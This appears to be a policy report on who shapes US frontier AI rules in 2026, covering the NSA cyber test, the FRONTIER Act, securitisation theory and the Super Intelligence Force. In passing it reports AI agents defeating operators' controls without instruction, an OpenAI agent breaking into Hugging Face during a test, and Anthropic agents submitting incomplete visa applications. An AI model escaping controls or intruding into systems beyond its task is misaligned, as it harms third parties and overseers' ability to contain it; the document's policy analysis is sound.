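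Its recent work with the NSA and CISA illustrates what such specialists can offer. In October 2026 the three bodies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* summarises. The practices cover cases in which an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions by itself, defeats its operator's controls without being instructed to. Under the guidance, developers should watch for unexpected activity and shut it down, confirm that they have contained the agent before letting it resume work, and notify the government. The guidance draws partly on CAISI's experience of running secure tests on frontier models, and few procurement offices could have written it.

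The centre is in poor shape, however. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The government hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. By November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. It also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after a September order required agencies to replace the words "artificial intelligence".

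In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reported that a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. If a few agencies in the same city have trouble coordinating, keeping procurement officials out does not guarantee quick decisions. A supporter of the narrow approach could fairly reply that more participants would have made the trouble worse.

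The obvious remedy is a larger budget, which Egan and colleagues had requested a year earlier. Until that happens, much of the argument for leaving matters to the testers applies to a considerably stronger agency than the one the United States has now.

### The fear of falling behind

Cameron Stanley, who runs the CDAO, sees the danger in the United States holding back its own AI. On September 23, 2026, hours before China's president, Xi Jinping, was due in the country, Stanley told a Punchbowl News event that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", MeriTalk reported. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that day to pause advanced development until safeguards exist. Eleven days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that companies must improve their models more slowly. Stanley accepted that any technology carries risks, but said that the country had to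 maintain its dominance and that the department wanted to use the companies' commercial lead.

If delay is the main danger, a voluntary 30-day check by a few specialists may be about as much review as the country can safely allow. This reasoning links Stanley's view to the June order, which is also framed as a way to speed up the use of AI.

As evidence, Stanley said that up to 2 million people a week now use GenAI.mil, compared with perhaps 80,000 who used AI across the whole department before its launch. These numbers show that staff want the tools, but not how much military advantage the country would lose if the next model came out a month later, or what malicious users might do with that model.

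He also said that the American technology sector "is ahead" and "going to stay ahead", which suggests that the country could accept a short delay. The figures that Egan and colleagues collected support this. The United States had about 74 percent of the world's AI computing power, and its private investment in AI in 2024 was almost 12 times China's. Money and chips are only rough guides to who has the better models, and these figures are old by the standards of the field. Still, anyone who claims that a brief review would make the country lose its lead should explain how.

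"Disarmament" is also a misleading word for a slowdown. A country that disarms gives up weapons it already has, whereas a developer that pauses keeps its existing models and postpones the next one. Stanley has a better point about "unilateral", because an act of Congress would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. But Sanders also called for Trump and Xi to negotiate an international agreement, and a pause that both countries observed would not be unilateral.

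Falling behind China is also a risk, but tests on American models cannot measure it. Intelligence agencies are better placed to judge how close Chinese developers are and how China's armed forces use the technology. Those agencies could therefore investigate Stanley's worry, and they may or may not find it justified. An accident could also delay development longer than a review would. Egan and colleagues note that the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

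### Who can check a secret threshold

If the NSA director set the threshold too low, it would hold back a fairly harmless model, and the developer might complain but be unable to show that the test was faulty. If the threshold were too high, it would let a dangerous model through, and the public might learn of the mistake only after an attack. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the same office sets and applies the standard, with no outside expert in a position to catch errors.

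The usual argument for secrecy is that publication would ruin the tests, because attackers would learn which capabilities worry the government most and developers could train models on the questions. NIST withholds data in its own testing programme for a similar reason. The order does let officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may get some explanation of its result.

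That is a good defence of keeping test questions secret, but it doesn't justify everything the government has withheld. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reported that the nonprofit group Protect Democracy sued four agencies in September to obtain the framework's unclassified details, including who takes part and which rules govern access. A White House spokesperson replied, "Just because things are unclassified, that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them". That reply is hard to reconcile with the claim that secrecy protects the tests. An agency could keep every question secret and still publish who may serve as a trusted partner, how long restricted access may last and how a developer can appeal.

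The Federation of American Scientists proposes a middle course in which the Defense Department would appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have cleared staff and secure buildings. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The federation concedes that adding an assessor takes time and money but considers both manageable. These centres do not depend on AI companies for funding, so they could stand up to a developer. But they do work for the Defense Department, so they are not independent of government. They would probably catch technical mistakes but might be slower to tell a sponsor that its whole approach was wrong.

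Even an expert with full access would be limited by the science of AI testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make test results informative outside the settings in which the tests took place. In the same piece, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says that evaluations grow less accurate as systems grow more complex. An agent may also make a serious mistake on the way to a correct result. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent booking a flight, where a test that checks only whether the booking is correct will miss such a mistake.

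This weakens the argument for relying on testers alone. Military operators could help by telling testers which field conditions to reproduce, without setting the threshold themselves.

### What a cyber test leaves out

The June order's test deliberately measures only cyber capability, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens could fall below the threshold. The category of covered frontier model is therefore not a guide to how dangerous a model is overall. Other programmes may catch such a model, as the nuclear agency's work with Anthropic shows.

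A military buyer learns even less about supply from a cyber test. Suppose the NSA designates a model and its developer agrees to keep it among trusted partners for six months. The test will not show whether a maintenance contractor outside that group needs the model to update software already in service, whether the restriction cuts the Pentagon's vendors from three to one, or whether anyone besides the developer can retune the model. Dahlgren wanted someone to assess these supply problems.

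Defenders of the order can reply that it was never meant to answer such questions, and that the Pentagon can study its suppliers separately and send the results to whoever decides on restrictions. This reply is reasonable as long as somebody does the study and the test only informs a decision. It is weaker if a cyber designation in practice determines who gets a model and when, which critics of de facto licensing believe is already happening.

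The argument from speed is strongest for decisions about a single model. With at most 30 days, the NSA has no time to survey programme offices, and most of them would have nothing to add about whether the model can write an exploit. The argument is weaker for the threshold and the rules for trusted partners, because these apply to one model after another and officials had 60 days to write the first version. They could have spent a few weeks asking the department's buyers which restrictions would disrupt systems in service without delaying any release.

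## The case for keeping defence at a distance from civil rules

Dahlgren and the supporters of the NSA's role disagree about which security officials should shape frontier rules. Other critics think security officials of every kind already have too much influence over them. Most people who use ChatGPT or Claude are civilians, as are most of the people a bad rule would hurt. These critics want a civilian body to write the rules in public, and the armed forces to comment on drafts like any other large customer.

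### How a problem becomes a security problem

Critics of security framing often draw on securitisation theory, which the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, someone with authority declares that a danger threatens the survival of something people value, such as the state. If an audience, perhaps a parliament or the public, accepts the claim, the government can take measures that people would normally resist, such as secrecy, emergency powers or a decision without the usual debate. Otherwise, the matter stays in ordinary politics.

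The theory leaves open whether the danger is real. A government can use ordinary laws against a real danger, or emergency measures against an imaginary one. Buzan and his co-authors generally preferred ordinary politics and saw a resort to security as a sign that ordinary politics had failed, though they accepted that such a resort is sometimes unavoidable.

The June 2026 executive order fits part of this pattern, since the response to a declared threat to the country's infrastructure was a classified test. Two days after President Trump signed it, Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, opened a hearing of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, which he chairs. According to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), Ogles said that finding a serious unknown flaw in widely used software had until recently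 taken skilled researchers months. He said that frontier models were now "collapsing that timeline", and that the most advanced one was so dangerous that only about 50 large companies had received it. He concluded that the president was "right to act".

In other ways the order is a poor example of securitisation. Ogles's audience didn't have to accept anything, because the president had already acted and needed no vote. The order is voluntary on paper, which is mild for an emergency measure. Ogles also promised to watch how CISA carried out its part, and one of his four witnesses came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The export controls imposed on Anthropic's models ten days after the order are a better example, since officials used a power over foreign trade to end public access at home. But the Department of Commerce imposed those controls, which shows that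 a civilian department can securitise an issue too. Keeping defence officials away from a rule therefore won't by itself keep it in ordinary politics.

### Secrecy and accountability

When President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024, the American Civil Liberties Union objected. Patrick Toomey, deputy director of its National Security Project, argued that security agencies should not be left to police their own use of AI. The agencies can often withhold information about that use from the people it affects.

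His reasoning also applies to rules these agencies make for others. A developer can hardly contest a threshold it cannot see, and a hospital that loses access to a model may never learn why.

This is a strong argument against secret rules, but it doesn't settle which department should be in charge, since either a defence agency or a civilian one could publish its criteria or hide them.

### A customer who is also the judge

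The Department of Defense wants frontier models soon. Days after the June order, the president issued NSPM-11, a directive to speed up AI adoption across the national security agencies, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department now tests new models for danger while the White House presses it to use more of them.

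Heidy Khlaaf has made the most detailed case that this kind of pressure lowers standards. She is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, and has worked on the safety of nuclear plants and other systems in which a fault can kill people. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), she and Sarah Myers West explain that engineers in such fields start with a level of risk that society accepts and must then show that the system stays below it. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have replaced this practice with loosely defined tests of their own, and that fear of losing an arms race has helped to lower the standards for military use.

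They direct most of this at the AI industry. They also want military AI to meet the assurance standards that already apply to other defence systems, and some of the people who know those standards best work for the Defense Department. The officials who want the product quickly therefore have a much greater conflict of interest than the engineers who have to certify it.

Congress made a similar distinction in 1983, when it created a separate Pentagon office to oversee the operational testing of weapons because it didn't trust the armed services to evaluate the weapons they were buying. But in May 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered cuts that removed about half of that office's staff. An internal check is hard to rely on when the head of the department can shrink it that easily.

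The Commerce Department also has conflicts of interest, because its job includes promoting American business. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions about an Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling. The inquiry is new, and the department says it followed proper procedure in the case.

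Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, largely because the commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. The lesson was to separate promotion from regulation, and moving AI rules from Defense to Commerce doesn't do that.

### Harms that drop out

*Mind the Gap*, which Khlaaf and West wrote with Meredith Whittaker, argues that officials' focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has crowded out discussion of what armed forces already do with AI, such as surveillance and choosing targets. AI Now's *Artificial Power* (2025) makes a related point, stressing how employers' and public agencies' use of AI affects workers and consumers. A rule about mass casualties will not apply to a model that wrongly rejects thousands of job applicants.

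Recent bills partly support this. The FRONTIER Act, the main bipartisan proposal in Congress, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon, commits an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. This is a security definition of harm, although civilian legislators wrote it for a civilian department.

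Job losses and civil rights remain political issues, however. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the Democratic majorities elected in November to press for laws on workers' welfare and civil rights as well as on frontier safety. It cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The FRONTIER Act also leaves the states free to regulate businesses' use of AI through civil rights, consumer and privacy law.

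The complaint is right about the contents of frontier rules but too broad about the whole debate. A narrow bill on catastrophes may be sensible if other bills deal with jobs and discrimination. The danger is that Congress passes the narrow bill without taking up the others.

### Talk of a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at Cambridge, warned that describing AI as a race could help start one. If American officials say that China is racing ahead, American developers might shorten their safety tests to keep up. Chinese officials might then conclude that the Americans are racing and tell their own developers to hurry. The original claim would now be true, even if it was false when the Americans made it. Khlaaf and West make a similar argument about standards, and call the weakening of risk thresholds a "self-fulfilling prophecy"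 in their subtitle.

The argument depends on how much each side responds to what the other says. Chinese companies have commercial reasons to improve their models whatever American officials say. If they would have moved just as fast anyway, quieter language in Washington would change little. The size of the effect is largely a guess, because nobody can observe how the last few years would have gone without the rhetoric. But officials who talk about a race should at least consider that doing so may speed it up.

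Security arguments can also lead to restrictions. Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan push to include tighter limits on chip exports in the annual defence bill, with support from the Republican Speaker and the leader of the House Democrats. By contrast, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the bills from a broad AI package had reached the House floor by mid-September. A critic who wants Congress to pass something may be reluctant to give up the arguments that persuade it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh could reply that limiting China's access to chips is a way of racing and does nothing to make American developers more careful.

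### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to the committees on energy and commerce and on science, but not to those on armed services or intelligence.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. Within 180 days, this official would have to set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that large developers must publish, write licensing rules for outside verifiers, and define which changes to a model or framework trigger further duties. The Under Secretary would have to follow the usual procedure of publishing a draft and inviting comments, which anyone, including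 defence contractors, could submit.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts heavier duties on bigger developers. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for its models' expected benefits to outweigh the catastrophic risks.

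To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. The bill does not require it to show independence from government customers, though the Under Secretary might add that requirement.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would ordinarily lapse within 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in federal court.

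This answers much of the complaint about secrecy, because the Secretary would have to publish final orders and give written reasons for them. But officials could still redact orders on national security grounds, and the verifiers' reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests, though developers would have to publish redacted copies. A developer that supplied a model under confidentiality for security reasons could also delay its public report on that model, as long as the Under Secretary received the report.

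The bill does not require Commerce to consult the Defense Department, the NSA or any other intelligence agency. It requires consultation only within Commerce, where the Secretary must ask the Under Secretary's opinion about emergency orders but may ignore it. The Under Secretary can form panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks to advise on verifiers' licences, but these don't have to include people from defence. When the Secretary issues an emergency order, the only committees he must notify are those on commerce and the judiciary.

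The bill would also make these emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's use or release of a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Defense Department would lose any power of its own to act on that ground.

### The June draft and its rivals

The sponsors' earlier discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), was broader. It ran to 269 pages, included a title on the workforce, and would have written CAISI into law within Commerce. The Secretary of Commerce would have had to consult the Secretaries of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the White House science office before establishing the centre. The centre's director would then have worked with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, "as appropriate", on voluntary security standards.

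Saxena explains that the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it up. The House Science Committee advanced a separate bill on CAISI in late June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The safety duties went into the FRONTIER Act, without a consultation clause like the one on CAISI. In a release carried by Capitol Releases, the sponsors say they spent seven weeks revising the text after feedback. They list changes to the auditing, incident reporting and preemption of state law, but do not mention defence. The simplest explanation is that the clause belonged to the CAISI part and stayed there. There is no sign that the sponsors decided to exclude the Pentagon.

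Other members of Congress would give security agencies much more power. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would have the Commerce Department write rules in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a model for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension. They would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, unless the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

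The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others, but that breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The speed of the response fits the pattern securitisation theorists describe, and the mismatch between the bill and the breach is a good reason to let a slower process check the drafting.

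The FRONTIER Act may change. On November 19 Trahan outlined a version that would keep stronger state laws, set up an Office of AI Security in Commerce and let officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The full text had not appeared by late November, and Obernolte had not signed on. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

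### The European exclusion

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further than the FRONTIER Act in separating civil rules from defence. It does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to the preamble, this is because national security remains the responsibility of each member state under the EU treaties, and because international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

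The word "exclusively" limits the Act's exclusion for military AI systems. If an army lends a targeting system to the police, the Act applies to the police's use of it. A system sold for both military and civilian purposes also has to comply. The exclusion covers AI systems, but developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, the heaviest of which are presumed to apply once training uses more than 10^25 operations. A company that sells a frontier model across Europe therefore has to meet the model rules even if several armies are among its customers.

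The FRONTIER Act has a narrower exclusion. Its definition of catastrophic risk does not cover risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". A developer would still have to assess its model for misuse by terrorists, but could leave out what might go wrong when the Air Force uses it lawfully. The bill separately defines a critical safety incident to include any loss of control of a model, so a developer would apparently still have to report a loss of control on a military network.

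### A cost that nobody has to count

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could unintentionally disrupt military work. Suppose criminals find a way to attack power stations with a model, and the Secretary of Commerce suspends the model. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. The order binds the developer and anyone who knowingly acts together with the developer. A contractor that had adapted the model with the developer's help to schedule aircraft repairs might have to stop work that day. The developer could ask for a hearing, but the courts normally could not review the order while it was still provisional.

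A supporter of the civilian approach can reply that the Secretary may limit an order to particular users or purposes, and so could exempt the repair depot. He is also free to consult the Defense Department first. The department would probably see important drafts of ordinary regulations anyway, because the White House usually circulates them among departments before an agency issues them.

These replies are fair for regulations, which take months. They are less convincing for an emergency order, when the Secretary has to act quickly and may not know that the repair depot exists. The bill could require him to ask the Defense Department which systems an order would interrupt, without giving the department a veto. This would be compatible with nearly everything the critics want, because they object to defence officials deciding what is safe, and listing the affected systems would not give officials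 that power.

The verifiers would face a similar gap when they had to weigh a model's benefits against its risks in their regular reports. Usefulness to the armed forces is presumably a benefit, but nobody would be responsible for telling the verifiers how large that benefit is.

Outside verifiers may also know too little about the risks. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. The bill lets verifiers subcontract specialised work, which helps if the subcontractor has the clearances. Otherwise a verifier could miss a danger that intelligence officers already know about.

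### Military uses without rules

The other worry is that military uses will end up outside the rules if defence officials stay out of the drafting. Civilian drafters may not know enough to regulate a targeting system, and it is easier to leave it out.

The history of the European exclusion suggests a different cause for the gap. The European Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only systems with exclusively military purposes. Member governments, negotiating through the Council, extended the exclusion to national security, and civil liberties groups such as the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law campaigned against it. Governments protecting their security powers widened the gap, so more defence influence over the drafting might well have made it even larger.

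Critics of security framing need to distinguish who writes a rule from whom it binds. Khlaaf and Toomey want outside standards to bind military and intelligence agencies, but a civilian rule that exempts those agencies sets an outside standard without binding them. The usual defence of such exemptions is that other rules cover military use, including the laws of war and the Defense Department's internal policies. The laws of war bind armies but contain little about how to test software. The department can rewrite its own policies at any time, which is close to the self-policing that Toomey criticised.

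Rules on the underlying model offer some protection in the meantime. If a developer has to test a model for loss of control before selling it to civilians, an army that buys the same model benefits from the test. But the army's own testers would have to run that test on any model the developer built only for military customers.

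## Who has taken part so far

Supporters of the three positions disagree partly about who already takes part, especially whether defence buyers are missing and whether security officials have too large a role. Lists of members and speakers can settle some of this.

### How to sort the participants

Six American forums between 2023 and 2026 offer a reasonable test of which officials have taken part: a Senate meeting, an advisory board, a public consultation, two bills that would create oversight bodies, and the Trump administration's new task force on AI. Each one's members, speakers or named agencies can be listed and sorted into the five groups of officials: political leaders, intelligence agencies, technical testers, military operators and acquisition professionals.

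People are classified here by the job they held when they took part. A retired general counts as a former operator and the head of an arms company as a seller, even if they know the Pentagon well.

Participants in a forum can have very different degrees of influence. Those with a vote share in the decision, although an advisory board decides only what to advise. Others must be consulted, but someone else makes the decision. The host has no obligation to act on what invited speakers say.

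Some officials are hard to classify. The head of an intelligence agency may be a political appointee with no background in intelligence. A seat for the NSA is formally a seat for the Department of Defense, but a signals intelligence officer can't say much about keeping aircraft software up to date.

All six forums dealt with the risks of AI or with national policy on it. A count of armed services committee hearings would include many more people in uniform, but those hearings are mostly about how the forces should use AI, while this debate is about rules for the companies that make it.

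### A meeting, a board and a consultation

In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums to prepare senators for legislation. The one on national security took place on December 6, with about 20 guests.

Several participants had once run parts of the Pentagon. Michèle Flournoy had been under secretary for policy and Eric Fanning Secretary of the Army. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who later backed SB 1047, had led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, one of the offices that became the CDAO. Fanning by then headed the Aerospace Industries Association, which represents defence manufacturers. Alex Karp of Palantir and Brian Schimpf of Anduril came from companies that sell software and drones to the armed forces. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union and Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center spoke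 for civil liberties.

The guest list included no serving officer or procurement official. The guest closest to maintenance work was perhaps Matthew Biggs, president of a union whose members include engineers at naval shipyards.

Former officials can be good substitutes for serving ones, since they know how the department works and can criticise it without permission. But their knowledge goes out of date. Shanahan retired in 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so he never had to buy or maintain a large language model for the armed forces.

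In April 2024, Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas announced his department's 22-member AI Safety and Security Board. None of its members worked for the Defense Department, though Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, had once run DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Kathy Warden, the chief executive of Northrop Grumman, was the only member from a company known mainly for weapons. The other members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia, an airline and an oil company, as well as a governor, a mayor, civil rights leaders and researchers.

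That is not very surprising, because the board was asked to advise on AI in critical infrastructure such as power and transport. In November 2024 it published a framework of voluntary responsibilities for developers, cloud companies and infrastructure owners. Two months later the Trump administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees.

The Commerce Department's consultation on open-weight models, in early 2024, was in theory the most accessible of the six forums because anyone could comment. More than 300 people and organisations did, including AI companies, universities and think tanks such as CNAS. President Biden's 2023 order required Commerce to consult the Secretary of State about open weights and let the Secretary of Commerce decide which other agencies were relevant. It guaranteed the Pentagon a say on what developers would have to disclose, but not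 on open weights, where Dahlgren thinks the Pentagon has most at stake as a customer.

A procurement official could have submitted a comment as a private citizen. Departments normally share their views with each other privately before a report comes out, and the Pentagon may well have done that here.

### Two bills and their lists

On December 19, 2024, Mitt Romney and four other U.S. senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The under secretary heading the office could have stopped a company from releasing a model if the company had not sufficiently reduced the model's chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks.

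The office would have had to coordinate with eight bodies: the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services; the Bureau of Industry and Security; NIST; the National Nuclear Security Administration; CISA; and the NSA. Each was to lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. The president could have added other agencies.

The NSA is the only part of the Department of Defense on the list, even though the bill's findings name the department first among the bodies that had warned about advanced AI. The omission was probably deliberate, since one of the sponsors, Jack Reed, chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee at the time. The sponsors probably chose agencies that know about the five kinds of risk the office was meant to handle. On that reasoning, a military procurement agency has nothing to contribute, because the office was meant to judge danger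 and had no instruction to weigh the harm a ban would do to the armed forces.

The duty to coordinate was also limited. The under secretary would have had to work with all eight bodies when designing the test that developers must run, but could have chosen which of them to involve in reviewing a particular model. The under secretary would then have decided alone, subject to an appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The under secretary would have needed experience of national security, and the staff would have had to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics, but not necessarily in procurement.

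The bill included a non-binding passage against letting new requirements keep new companies out of the market, a concern that a military buyer would share. Of the eight bodies, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which surveys the defence industrial base, was probably the best placed to notice if this happened. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from July 2026, would set up an AI Risk Board within NIST, whose members would have votes. The directors of NIST, CISA and the NSA and the Secretaries of Commerce and the Treasury would each choose at least one member. The Secretary of Commerce would also appoint experts from outside government, some from AI companies and some not, including people who know how to design tests of AI models.

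The board would decide by majority vote of those present. Its main duty would be to develop a process for determining which capabilities make a model a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. It would also draw up best practices on matters such as cybersecurity and the risk from a developer's own employees. Members would need security clearances, which the Secretary of Commerce would sponsor. They would also have to disclose their financial interests and withdraw from any vote that would directly benefit them or their employer.

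These provisions address two common reasons for keeping the group small, security clearance and conflicts of interest. If outside experts can get top-secret clearances for this purpose, a programme manager could too. If an employee of an AI company can sit on the board under conflict-of-interest rules, it is hard to see why an official who buys from that company could not.

Warner's bill reserves no seat for the Secretary of Defense, a military operator or a buyer, but it doesn't exclude them. The NSA's director may select any member he likes, and the Secretary of Commerce may appoint outsiders with any expertise he thinks would help, which could include a retired contracting officer. The bill doesn't fix the total number of members, so a much larger group of outsiders could outvote five members with relevant experience, or the reverse.

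The bill would give the NSA influence beyond its seat. A developer would have to give the agency's AI Security Center access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. Failure to do so would bring a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the NSA's security guidance, though the bill describes that guidance as voluntary. Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, which may help explain the bill's emphasis on the NSA.

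Under the bill, the NSA would run a secure test-bed where operators of critical infrastructure could see how a new model affects their systems before its public release. Other federal agencies could use the test-bed if they covered the cost. Buyers such as programme offices could presumably use it to check whether a new model threatened their software, but they would not learn how restricting that model would affect their suppliers.

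### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026. The name follows his order of five days earlier on replacing the words "artificial intelligence". His announcement, which ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reproduces, named four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who is in charge.
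- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law.
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering and its chief technology officer.
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce.

They report to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The White House did not publish the group's charter, but The Wall Street Journal and Politico obtained a copy, according to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*, which relays a report by Deutsche Welle. According to the Hindustan Times summary of that reporting, Clayton is chair, the other three are vice chairs, and Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. David Sacks, the previous White House AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary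 of state, are outside participants. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is also a member, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

This gives the Defense Department two places near the top of the government's main body on AI, more than it had in any earlier forum. Both are held by political appointees. Michael trained as a lawyer and was Uber's chief business officer from 2013 to 2017, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. He does know the customer's side of the AI market, because he oversaw the department's move away from Anthropic. The CDAO has reported to him since 2025.

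Still, his job is science and new technology. None of the published lists includes the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, a career procurement official, a serving military officer or Cameron Stanley, who runs the CDAO. Lopez reported that Hegseth brought Stanley, an Air Force veteran, in from the private sector for that job.

Clayton coordinates the intelligence agencies, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, points out that he will now lead discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. This is much closer to what critics of security framing fear than anything in the FRONTIER Act. But Clayton has spent most of his career in finance. He was a Wall Street lawyer, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and later a federal prosecutor, and the Senate confirmed him as intelligence chief only in July. As an example of how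 AI rules might develop, he cites the way financial regulators worked out risk models with banks. He may draw on the intelligence agencies' information, but he seems to approach regulation as a financial regulator would.

#### What it is supposed to produce

The group has 120 days to report to the president. The report is due on February 1, 2027 if that period began with the announcement, or around mid-February if it began when the group started work in mid-October. The topics are reportedly AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm excessive regulation could do.

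Under the charter, the group must also examine biological threats and risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply. It is to work with the Pentagon, the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Trade Commission on recommendations for improving the government's response. Career defence officials could contribute at that stage, and may already be doing so. But press accounts of the charter do not mention the supply or maintenance of military AI. Trump said in his announcement that the group would deal with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, but did not mention defence contractors.

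The Super Intelligence Force's leaders have so far talked mainly about accidents. In mid-October the group told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Clayton said the next day that the public wanted to know the government was "the cop on the beat", and that the group was considering compulsory reporting (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). His example was Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing.

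The Justice Department followed on November 5 by announcing its own task force, which National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes as the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* lists the parts of the department that send a representative, including the FBI and the antitrust, criminal and national security divisions.

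The Pentagon seems to have published nothing similar. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office and redesigned its website, and that experts have urged it to give the public the kind of information the CDAO used to supply.

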